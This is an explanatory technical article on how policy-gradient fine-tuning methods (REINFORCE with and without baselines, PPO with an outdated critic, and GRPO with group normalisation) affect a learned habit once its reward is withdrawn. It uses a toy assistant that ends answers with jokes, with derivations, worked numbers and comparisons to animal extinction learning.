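# Extinction of reinforced behaviours when reward is withdrawn in policy-gradient fine-tuning

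## What it means to withdraw reward from a trained model

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is further training for a language model that can already write. The model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make assistants more helpful in conversation and to improve models at tasks such as mathematics. It can also give a model habits, because whatever reliably accompanies a high score tends to become more frequent, whether or not anybody wanted it. If the developer later stops rewarding a habit, does the model drop it?

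Suppose a developer trains an assistant with a scorer that gives one point to any answer that ends with a joke. After enough training, nearly every answer ends with one, even on serious topics. The developer then sets the points for jokes to zero and continues training. Jokes no longer raise the score, but they don't lower it either. What the model does next depends on what else still earns points, whether training still includes the prompts that led to jokes, and which version of the training algorithm the developer uses. A report that says only that the reward was removed omits these details.

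### How the training works

Each round starts with a prompt from a training set. The model writes one or more outputs, the scorer gives each output a number (the reward), and the algorithm uses those numbers to change the model's weights a little. The next round starts from the changed model. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training that often runs to thousands or millions of such rounds. The scorer may be another model that predicts which answers people prefer, or a program that checks whether a solution is correct.

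A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one at random, according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. If the joking assistant's policy gives a probability of 0.9 to ending with a joke on some prompt, about nine in ten of its answers to that prompt will end with one. The joking habit weakens on that prompt if this probability falls.

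Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic rule for changing the weights, which he named REINFORCE. For one output $y$, sampled in response to a prompt $x$ and scored with a reward $r$, the plainest form of the rule changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

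Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the output, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number that scales the step. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the output's log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient makes the output more likely. The update multiplies the gradient by the reward, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1. A reward of −1 moves them in the opposite direction, which makes the output less likely, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

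The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward for the whole answer acts on every token. If an answer about a tax return earns a point for containing a joke, the point applies to the explanation as much as to the punchline. Training singles out the joke only over many samples, because answers with a joke score higher than answers without one. Williams describes REINFORCE this way, as a method that works by measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward.

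This way of learning has two consequences for withdrawal. The algorithm can act directly only on outputs that the model samples. It also doesn't store old jokes and the points they earned, because policy-gradient methods learn from recently generated samples, as Lambert notes, while some other kinds of reinforcement learning store and reuse past experience. Under the plain rule, the former reward continues to affect the model only through the weights it changed.

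### Baselines, groups and the reference model

Developers usually add to this rule, often with a *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before the update. The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected reward and can be as simple as a moving average of recent rewards. It makes the updates less noisy and, as Lambert points out, leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on which output the model sampled. Williams's general formula already included a baseline, so "plain REINFORCE" here means the version with a baseline of zero.

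The *advantage* is the reward minus the baseline, and its sign determines whether the update makes a sampled output more or less likely. An answer that receives a reward of 0.7 when the baseline is 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2 and becomes more likely. With a baseline of 0.9, the same answer has an advantage of −0.2 and becomes less likely, although its reward is still positive.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning. It samples several outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper's training run) and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each output's advantage estimate is its reward minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so an output is reinforced only if its reward is above the average. *OR Else* (2026), a later paper on the update rule, notes that how informative the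 estimate is depends partly on how diverse the group's rewards are.

The *KL penalty* is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. In the joke example, the original assistant seldom joked, so the penalty pulls the joke rate back down towards the old level whatever reward the scorer gives.

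That pull depends on the training setup. Lambert reports that many training recipes for reasoning models turn off the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative variant of GRPO that resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each iteration. If such a reset came after the policy had learned to joke, the penalty would pull it towards joking.

### Three ways to take a reward away

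*Total withdrawal* means that no output to a given prompt earns reward any longer. If the scorer gave points only for jokes, setting those points to zero has this effect. The model still answers the same prompts, but every answer scores zero, with or without a joke.

In *selective withdrawal*, the behaviour earns nothing while other outputs to the same prompt still earn reward. If the developer now gives the point to answers that end with a one-line summary, an answer about tax returns scores zero when it ends with a joke and one when it ends with a summary. The joke also scores zero under total withdrawal, but here the alternatives can earn reward.

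With *dropped prompts*, the developer removes the prompts that evoke the behaviour from training. Suppose the assistant jokes only in casual conversation, and the new training set contains only programming problems. The model then samples no jokes during training, so none are scored. The joke rate in casual conversation can still change, but only as a side effect, because updates on programming problems alter weights that the model also uses in conversation.

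A developer can easily end up between these cases without noticing. Suppose the old scorer gave one point for a correct answer and another for a joke, and the developer removes only the point for the joke. A correct answer now earns one point with or without a joke. If joking is unrelated to correctness, the score is now unrelated to joking too, so the average update from reward neither raises nor lowers the joke rate.

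None of these changes penalises the behaviour. A penalty is a negative reward, and under the plain rule it reverses the step, so sampling a joke makes it less likely. A reward of zero only cancels the step. Researchers had names for this difference long before language models. Williams showed that one version of his rule, with no baseline and with rewards of either 0 or 1, coincides with *linear reward-inaction*, an older scheme for choosing between two actions. In that scheme, a reward makes the action taken more likely and the absence of a reward changes nothing. He compared a close relative of that scheme with the *associative reward-penalty* rule, which has an extra term that shifts probability away from the action just taken when the reward is zero.

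The effect of setting the reward for jokes to zero therefore depends on how the algorithm uses a zero reward. A baseline further blurs the distinction between withdrawing reward and penalising, because a reward of zero against a baseline of one gives an advantage of −1, the same multiplier that an explicit penalty of −1 would give without a baseline.

### The comparison with animals

Oxford University Press' *Glossary* for Bouton's textbook on learning and behaviour defines *extinction* as a reduction in the strength or probability of a learned behaviour when reinforcement for it stops. Psychologists use the word both for withdrawing the reward and for the decline that results. Here it means only the decline, so that we can describe cases where a developer withdrew a reward and no extinction followed. Extinction does not imply that the learning has gone. A rat that has learned to press a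 lever for food presses less and less once the food stops, but it may start again if it returns to the box after a break. Psychologists call this *spontaneous recovery*.

The same glossary distinguishes extinction from punishment, in which something unpleasant follows the behaviour, and from omission, in which the behaviour prevents a reward. Selective withdrawal looks more like omission than extinction in the strict sense, because ending an answer with a joke now forfeits the point that a summary would have earned. Anyone comparing a fine-tuning run with an animal experiment has to check that the two procedures match before comparing their outcomes.

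The comparison is natural because the vocabulary of reinforcement came from psychology. *The etymology of basic concepts in the experimental analysis of behavior* (Dinsmoor, 2004) traces "reinforcement" to Pavlov's 1927 account of reflexes in dogs, and adds that many such terms have changed substantially in meaning since they were introduced. Computer scientists borrowed ideas as well as words. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a memoir of four decades in the field, Barto (2019) gives the field's basic principle as the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1911. Under this law, responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in the same situation, and those followed by discomfort become less likely. The publisher's description of Sutton's *Reinforcement Learning*, an edited volume of research papers, goes further and suggests that one could regard the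 whole field as the "reverse engineering" of processes such as operant conditioning, the learning of actions from their consequences.

A shared vocabulary is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, as Thorndike's law shows. The law covers responses followed by satisfaction or discomfort, but not responses followed by neither, which is the case at issue when a reward drops to zero. Its wording does not settle what happens then. One could apply the rule of plain REINFORCE and conclude that nothing changes, or one could say that an animal used to food experiences its absence as a kind of discomfort. The glossary calls this *frustration*, a motivational response to a reward smaller than expected, which is close to a description of a negative advantage.

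### A simple claim

Plain REINFORCE leaves an unrewarded behaviour unchanged because a reward of zero produces an update of zero, whereas baselines, group normalisation and KL penalties suppress it. This suggests that the joking assistant would keep its jokes under plain REINFORCE but lose them under the algorithms that developers actually use.

The claim is only partly true. Even plain REINFORCE makes the jokes less likely under selective withdrawal, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one and any increase for a rewarded summary comes partly from the jokes. Group normalisation works only when rewards differ within a group, and they don't differ when every answer scores zero.

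## Zero reward with and without a baseline

To check this claim, we can reduce the joking assistant to one prompt and one choice, whether to end its answer with a joke. It does so with probability $p$, which is set by one adjustable number, the log-odds (or *logit*) $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $z = 0$ the two endings are equally likely, and at $z \approx 2.2$ nine answers in ten end with a joke. A real model has billions of weights and countless possible answers, but the small version keeps the two features that matter here, random sampling and a step proportional to the reward.

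Williams derived the update for a unit of exactly this form. Let $y = 1$ when the sampled answer has a joke and $y = 0$ when it doesn't. With reward $r$, baseline $b$ and step size $\alpha$, REINFORCE changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\,(r - b)\,(y - p)$$

At $p = 0.9$ the last factor is 0.1 for an answer with a joke and −0.9 for an answer without one. A sampled joke moves the logit only a little because jokes were already likely. For the same advantage, an answer without a joke moves it nine times as far in the opposite direction.

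### The baseline and the average update

The model produces the small factor nine times in ten and the large one once in ten, so the average factor is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0. The same holds for any policy, including a full language model:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

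The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. The rest follows because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A baseline multiplies this average gradient by a number, and any number times zero is zero. The average update is therefore the same with and without the baseline:

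$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Williams's proof requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled output. A baseline that was higher for answers with jokes would violate this condition and lower the joke rate by itself.

The result concerns an average over everything the model could sample with its current weights. A training run instead updates the weights using a few sampled outputs, then samples again from the changed model. Two runs with different baselines can therefore end with different weights, even though the average update for any given weights is the same with either baseline.

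### When nothing earns reward

When all reward is withdrawn and there is no baseline, every update is zero, so the joke rate stays at 0.9 throughout training, without random fluctuation.

If the algorithm uses a baseline, and the baseline is 1 when the developer withdraws the reward (a round figure for a model that has been earning the point nearly every time), every answer now has an advantage of −1. The algorithm therefore makes whatever the model samples less likely. With a step size of 0.1, a sampled joke changes the logit by 0.1 × (−1) × 0.1 = −0.01. An answer without a joke changes it by 0.1 × (−1) × (−0.9) = +0.09, which makes jokes *more* likely. The average change is zero because the model samples nine jokes for every answer without one.

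The simple claim fails in this case because the outdated baseline turns a reward of zero into a penalty on every answer, with or without a joke, and so favours neither. By contrast, a real penalty of −1 on jokes alone, with no baseline, would lower the logit by 0.009 per sample on average.

A short run can still look like extinction, because most of the samples are jokes and each joke lowers the joke rate. In about one run in three, the first ten answers all have jokes ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), which lowers the joke rate from 0.90 to 0.89 even with the baseline held at 1. The next answer without a joke would undo most of that drop. The steps are more unequal at higher joke rates. With $p = 0.999$, a joke lowers the logit by 0.0001 and an answer without a joke raises it by almost 0.1, but in roughly six runs in ten, the first 500 answers all have jokes. An observer could easily mistake the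 slow, steady decline in those runs for the start of extinction.

The steps shrink as the baseline falls towards zero. In the moving average that Williams describes, each new baseline is a weighted mix of the latest reward and the old baseline. If the latest reward has a weight of 0.01, the baseline falls from 1 to 0.5 after 69 unrewarded answers and to 0.01 after about 460. The sum of the random steps over that decline has a standard deviation of about 0.21 in the logit, which would leave the joke rate between 0.88 and 0.92 in most runs. After that, the updates are close to zero and the policy barely changes.

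The cancellation is exact for the logit but only approximate for the probability. The curve that converts logits to probabilities flattens as it approaches 1, so a step down in the logit lowers the probability slightly more than an equal step up raises it. In this example, the average joke rate falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a decline to count as extinction.

A baseline averaged over many kinds of prompt may never fall to zero if only some of them lose their reward. Suppose answers to programming prompts still receive a reward of 1, while answers to casual prompts now receive 0. A single moving average over both might settle at 0.5, and every answer to a casual prompt would then have an advantage of −0.5 for the rest of training. The logit would drift randomly, typically by about 1.5 over 10,000 such answers, which is enough to take the joke rate from 0.9 to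 below 0.7 or above 0.97. Two developers who ran the same training with different random seeds could report opposite results. Williams's framework allows a baseline that depends on the prompt, which avoids the problem.

### When other answers still earn reward

Selective withdrawal, by contrast, lowers the joke rate even without a baseline. Suppose an answer with a joke now earns 0 and any other answer earns 1. Sampling a joke then leaves the logit unchanged. Sampling an answer without a joke changes it by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.9) = −0.09. This happens once in ten samples, so the average change is −0.009 per sample. The joke rate falls entirely because of updates on answers without jokes.

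Adding a baseline changes the individual steps but not their average. The table gives the change in the logit at $p = 0.9$ with a step size of 0.1.

| Baseline | Answer with a joke | Answer without a joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.009 |
| 0.1 (expected reward after the change) | −0.001 | −0.081 | −0.009 |
| 0.9 (expected reward before the change) | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
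| 1 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.009 |

The third row uses a baseline of 0.9, which was accurate before the change, when jokes earned the point and the model joked nine times in ten. This outdated value happens to be the best baseline right after the change, because every sample then moves the logit by the same amount and the randomness disappears. As the baseline catches up with the new rewards, it drops towards 0.1, and the decline in joking again depends mostly on the occasional answer without a joke.

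The average change in the table is $-\alpha\,p(1-p)$. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form for a choice between two options, which multiplies $p(1-p)$ by the difference between their average rewards. If answers without a joke earned only 0.1 more than answers with one, rather than 1 more, extinction would take ten times as long.

#### How long extinction takes

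For small steps, we can treat the average decline as a smooth curve. Measure time in units of $1/\alpha$ updates, with one sampled answer per update, so that one unit is ten updates at a step size of 0.1. Then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -p(1-p) = -\frac{1}{e^{z} + 2 + e^{-z}}$$

The time for the joke rate to fall from a starting value $p_0$, with logit $z_0$, to one half is

$$T = \int_0^{z_0} \left(e^{z} + 2 + e^{-z}\right) dz = e^{z_0} - e^{-z_0} + 2 z_0$$

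The term $e^{z_0}$ is simply the starting odds, $p_0/(1-p_0)$, and it dominates once the joke rate is high.

| Starting joke rate | Time to fall to 0.5 | Updates at step size 0.1 | Samples per answer without a joke, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | about 130 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 108 | about 1,080 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | about 10,100 | 1,000 |

Extinction takes roughly ten times as long each time the gap between the starting rate and 100% shrinks tenfold. An assistant that jokes 99.9% of the time takes more than nine times as long to stop as one that jokes 99% of the time, though a user would hardly notice the difference in how often they joke.

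Saturation slows extinction because the rewarded alternatives become rare. When the model produces an answer without a joke, the reward moves the logit by nearly the full step size, whether the probability of a joke is 0.99 or 0.999. But such answers are a tenth as common at 0.999, and without a baseline the logit doesn't change until the next one appears.

The decline is also hard to see while it is happening. Starting from 0.999, the joke rate takes about 905 of the 1,013 units to reach 0.99, then only 108 more to fall to one half. On a plot of the joke rate, the behaviour would seem unaffected for nine-tenths of the time and then collapse. A developer who stopped the run halfway would probably conclude that the habit had survived the loss of its reward, even though the logit had been falling all along.

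The same equation with its sign reversed describes how the habit formed, when jokes earned the point and other answers earned nothing. So in this model, each unit of training that pushed the joke rate further above one half takes one unit to undo, and training that continues long after the behaviour looks fully established still adds to the time needed to remove it. Below one half the curve is a mirror image. Starting from 0.5, the joke rate takes 13 units to reach 0.1 and 1,013 units to reach 0.001, and it never reaches zero.

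These times describe the average path of an isolated choice, and they will not carry over unchanged to a language model. Different prompts share weights, so an unfunny answer to one prompt can lower the joke rate on another, which may speed up extinction. Optimisers that rescale the gradient also change the step counts. I expect the dependence on saturation to carry over better than the exact times, because an algorithm that relies on the model's own samples can't reward an alternative that the model doesn't produce.

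### Committal behaviour

A baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can affect which output a policy settles on as well as the amount of noise. Williams considered a unit with two possible outputs, both with positive rewards, and no baseline. Each output becomes more likely whenever the unit produces it, so the unit can settle permanently on the worse one, even though its average movement is towards the better one. A baseline between the two rewards makes every step go towards the better output, as in the middle rows of the first table.

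Chung and colleagues studied this effect and called it *committal* behaviour. With a low baseline, most advantages are positive, so the algorithm usually reinforces the actions it samples and the policy soon becomes nearly deterministic. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so each update usually makes the sampled actions less likely and the policy stays varied for longer.

Most of their experiments use the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales the update according to how strongly each weight affects the policy. In the settings they studied, this means dividing the step for the sampled action by that action's probability. Their simplest test is a choice between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 0, with the baseline fixed at −1. A reward of zero then gives an advantage of +1, so the algorithm strengthens the zero-reward option every time it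 is sampled. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the zero-reward option, with the largest step size doing worst. They also proved that such a run has a positive probability of choosing that option forever.

An outdated baseline can also have the opposite effect to the baseline of 1. If earlier training gave mostly negative scores, the baseline may still be below zero when the scores change to zero, and an unrewarded behaviour then becomes slightly more likely each time the model samples it. When all reward is withdrawn, these increases still cancel on average in plain REINFORCE, but the natural gradient makes them large enough for some runs to get stuck.

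Another experiment starts much like selective withdrawal, with three options that pay 1, 0.7 and 0 and an initial policy that chooses the worthless one about 88% of the time. To rule out noise as the explanation, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give equal variance, one 0.5 above the least-variance baseline and one 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 plotted runs found the best option. With the lower one, the policy quickly became deterministic, and some runs abandoned the worthless option but committed too early to the one that paid 0.7. Some runs with the least-variance baseline also settled on that option.

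The evidence is weaker for the ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what developers use on language models. Chung and colleagues proved that, for two options, it converges in probability to the better one whatever the baseline. The average movement always points towards the better option, and the size of each random step is bounded, so the noise can't outweigh it indefinitely. The proof does not guarantee fast convergence, and in their simulations, ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse option for a long time. In a grid of four rooms with goals of different value, the natural gradient again did worse with low baselines, but the ordinary gradient showed little difference between baselines of equal variance. They write that the differences between the two methods are not fully understood.

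Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, use a measure called the *committal rate*. Imagine that the algorithm samples the same action $a$ at every step, and ask how fast the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. The committal rate is

$$\kappa = \sup\left\{k \ge 0 : \limsup_{t \to \infty}\; t^{k}\,\big[1 - \pi_t(a)\big] < \infty \right\}$$

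The rate is 1 if the other actions' probability shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. When the rate is above 1, the probabilities of sampling another action add up to a finite number over all future steps, so there is a real chance that the algorithm never samples one again. When the probability shrinks no faster than $1/t$, the sum is infinite and the algorithm is certain to sample another action eventually.

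For positive rewards, Mei and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate without a baseline and a rate of 1 when the baseline equals the policy's expected reward. With this baseline, as the policy settles on one action, its expected reward approaches that action's reward, so the advantage shrinks towards zero and the steps shrink with it. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain why the baseline helps.

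For the joking assistant under plain REINFORCE with no baseline, the same calculation gives $dz/dt = 1 - p$ while jokes still earn 1 and every sample is a joke. The probability of any other answer then shrinks like $1/t$, a committal rate of 1. The policy therefore keeps sampling other answers, at ever longer intervals, which is why the extinction times above are long but finite. Once jokes earn nothing, further jokes don't change the logit, so the policy commits no further.

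A policy can take a very long time to escape a suboptimal action, though. In one simulation with 20 actions, Mei and colleagues started the policy with a probability of about 0.88 on an action worth 0.95 on average, when the best action was worth 0.97. The policy took about 8 million updates to escape. The tiny reward gap and very noisy rewards made this a hard case, but the algorithm also used the exact expected reward as its baseline, an advantage that fine-tuning lacks.

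Chung and colleagues suggest sampling from a separate distribution that gives every action enough probability, and correcting the updates for the difference between the two distributions. For the natural gradient, they prove that this leads to the best action with any bounded baseline. For the joking assistant, this would mean including some answers without jokes in every batch, which directly addresses the shortage of alternatives.

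### Outdated critics in PPO

The methods described so far give each answer one reward and one baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) works token by token. Lambert describes it as the starting point for many early efforts to train language models on human feedback. PPO trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict at each point in an answer how much reward is still to come. A change in the reward can also make the critic's predictions outdated. Whether this affects the average update depends on how PPO computes the advantage.

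The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the difference between what the critic predicted before a token and what it predicts afterwards, plus any reward received at that point:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the text including it, and $V$ is the critic's prediction. Lambert notes that language-model training normally leaves future rewards undiscounted, as this formula does. GAE then adds up the differences from token $t$ to the end of the answer, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each token:

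$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage estimate is the total remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$. Because $V(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, it is a valid baseline, and the critic's errors, however large, do not change the expected gradient.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the intermediate predictions no longer fully cancel, so a token's advantage depends partly on $V(s_{t+1})$, a prediction about text that already includes the token. This violates the condition in Williams's proof, and an outdated critic can change the average direction of the update.

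Suppose the assistant introduces its jokes with a particular token, which it chooses with probability 0.9, and otherwise continues without a joke. While jokes earned a reward of 1, the critic learned to predict 0.9 before the choice, 1 after the lead-in to a joke and 0 after a plain continuation. The developer then withdraws all reward. If $n$ more tokens follow the lead-in, the lead-in's advantage is $0.1 - \lambda^n$. The 0.1 is the rise in the critic's prediction when the lead-in appears, and $\lambda^n$ is the missing reward at the end, discounted by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token after the lead-in. The plain continuation has an advantage of −0.9.

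With $\lambda = 1$, both choices have an advantage of −0.9 and the average update is zero, as before. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the outdated critic still credits the start of the joke for a reward that no longer arrives. If there are 20 more tokens to go, the lead-in has an advantage of about −0.26, compared with −0.9 for the plain continuation, so the average update makes the lead-in *more* likely. If there are 45 or more, the lead-in's advantage is positive.

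The effect can reverse the result of selective withdrawal for a while. If plain continuations now earn 1, jokes earn nothing, and both endings are 20 tokens long, the lead-in's advantage is still −0.26 and the plain continuation's is about −0.54. Jokes therefore become more common at first. With $\lambda = 1$, the plain continuation's advantage would be a full point higher than the lead-in's.

This lasts only until the critic learns the new rewards, which it does unevenly. The model samples jokes constantly, so the critic's prediction after a lead-in soon drops to zero. It rarely samples plain continuations, so the critic may keep predicting zero reward after them long after they have begun to earn it. During that period the plain continuation leads by only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and jokes decline at about a third of the speed they would with $\lambda = 1$. Saturation slows the critic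 for the same reason that it slows the policy. These figures follow from the formula and a deliberately simple critic, and a real critic's errors would be less regular.

PPO also limits how far it changes the policy on one batch of samples. When it takes several gradient steps on a batch, it stops pushing down an output once that output's probability has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%. Under total withdrawal with an outdated baseline, the rarer output reaches this limit sooner. In the one-logit example, the logit has to change by 0.25 for the probability of an answer without a joke to fall by 20%, but by 1.25 for the probability of a joke to fall that much. The limit therefore stops increases in joking earlier than decreases, so the pushes that cancelled exactly in plain REINFORCE can leave a slight decline in joking.

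## Group-relative advantages when outputs stop earning reward

GRPO has no critic that can become outdated. Its baseline comes from the group it has just sampled, so a change in the rewards changes the baseline in the same round. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

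If the developer withdraws all reward from the joking assistant, every reward in the group is 0, so the average is 0 and every advantage is 0. No answer moves the weights, whether or not it contains a joke. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO as REINFORCE with the group's average as its baseline, and point out that a group with equal rewards contributes a gradient of exactly zero. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this advantage collapse. An assistant that jokes nine times in ten will keep doing so for the rest of the run, as it does under REINFORCE without a baseline.

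Group normalisation doesn't suppress an unrewarded behaviour by itself. GRPO compares an answer only with the other answers in its group, not with what the model earned earlier in training. When a joke that used to earn 1 now earns 0, the group's average has also dropped to 0, so the joke's reward isn't below average.

The policy stops changing only if the rewards are exactly equal and there is no KL penalty, since the penalty acts whatever the reward. A program that checks for jokes can give every answer exactly zero. A learned reward model will usually score answers slightly differently, and dividing by $s$ turns differences of a thousandth of a point into advantages as large as those from differences of a whole point. If these small differences are unrelated to jokes, the average change in the joke rate is still zero, but the logit drifts at random. With groups of eight, a step size of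 0.1 and a starting joke rate of 0.9, the logit would typically drift by about 1 over 10,000 groups, which would move the joke rate to roughly 0.75 or 0.96.

### Which groups lower the joke rate

Under selective withdrawal, where summaries earn 1 and jokes earn 0, rewards differ only in mixed groups, which contain at least one answer of each kind. All other groups are *zero-signal groups*. If the model jokes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is a zero-signal group with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for correct and incorrect answers. When $p$ is close to 1, the second term is negligible, and nearly all zero-signal groups contain only jokes.

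| Joke rate | Groups of 8 with only jokes | Groups of 64 with only jokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 94% |

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate when most groups become zero-signal. For groups of eight, this happens when the rewarded outputs have a combined probability below 0.083, which here means a joke rate above about 0.92.

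These percentages assume the same joke rate on every prompt. Nie and colleagues proved that differences between prompts can only increase the share of zero-signal groups. In an extreme case, an assistant that always jokes on nine prompts out of ten and never on the tenth has an average joke rate of 0.9, but every group is uniform, so none of them can lower it. They measured a milder case with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, which answered about a third of a set of school maths problems correctly. If its success rate had been the same on every problem, 56% of groups of two would have been zero-signal. They measured 90%, because the model always failed on more than half of the problems and always succeeded on nearly a quarter.

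### How far a mixed group moves the policy

Suppose one answer in a group of eight ends with a summary and earns a reward of 1, while the other seven end with jokes and earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The summary's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each joke's is −0.125 / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. For a group of size $G$ with a single rewarded answer, the two values are $\sqrt{G-1}$ and $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. Some software, including Nie and colleagues' trainer, divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when calculating the standard deviation, which changes the values for this group to +2.47 and −0.35.

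GRPO gives the jokes in such a group negative advantages, but these account for little of the decline. At a joke rate of 0.99, the logit rule from the previous section multiplies each joke's advantage by 0.01 and the summary's by −0.99, so the seven jokes together contribute about −0.03 and the one summary contributes −2.62.

The total change for any group, averaged over its answers, has a simple form. With $y_i = 1$ for an answer with a joke and $y_i = 0$ for one without,

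$$\Delta z = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_i A_i\,(y_i - p) = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_i A_i\,y_i = -\alpha\, s$$

The second step works because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so $p$ drops out. Without the division by the standard deviation, the change would be $-\alpha s^2$. Rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the division always makes the step larger, especially when the rewards in the group are nearly all the same.

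Aphale and Liu give the average of $s^2$ as $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$. For groups of eight, subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by $s$ therefore lowers the joke rate seven-eighths as fast as plain REINFORCE, because the average includes each answer's own reward. If the result is also divided by $s$, the joke rate initially falls 2.3 times as fast as under plain REINFORCE when it starts at 0.9, and 2.6 times as fast when it starts at 0.99. This factor approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65, as the joke rate approaches 1.

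Normalised GRPO extinguishes the behaviour in fewer updates than plain REINFORCE, but saturation slows both in the same way. Starting from a joke rate of 0.999, normalised GRPO needs about 3,900 updates to bring the rate down to one half, while REINFORCE needs about 10,100 at the same step size. Each GRPO update averages over eight answers, so it uses eight times as many samples as a REINFORCE update. When the alternative answer becomes ten times rarer, so do mixed groups, and extinction takes about ten times as long.

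### The link between reward spread and the gradient

Neither GRPO nor the one-logit example is needed for a uniform reward to stop learning. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

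Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weights can affect the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. The last factor is the standard deviation of the reward over everything the model might output. The bound doesn't depend on whether the expected reward is high or low. The expected gradient is zero whether every output earns the lowest possible reward or every output earns the highest.

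Under total withdrawal, the standard deviation of the reward is zero, so the expected gradient is zero for a full language model too. Under selective withdrawal, the standard deviation falls from 0.3 at a joke rate of 0.9 to about 0.03 at 0.999. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, and in the joke example the gradient shrinks much faster than that limit.

Razin and colleagues also proved a version for PPO, with an extra term for how far the policy has moved since it produced the current samples. That version assumes an accurate baseline, so it doesn't rule out the temporary effects of an outdated critic.

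They name "reverse an existing behavior" as one of the situations in which this causes trouble, and one of their experiments comes close to testing it. They first taught small networks to give several randomly chosen labels to each training example, such as an image of a handwritten digit. Then they gave a single label a reward of +1 and every other label −1. For some examples, the rewarded label wasn't one the network had learned to give. The old labels now earned the minimum reward, but so did almost everything else the network was likely to produce.

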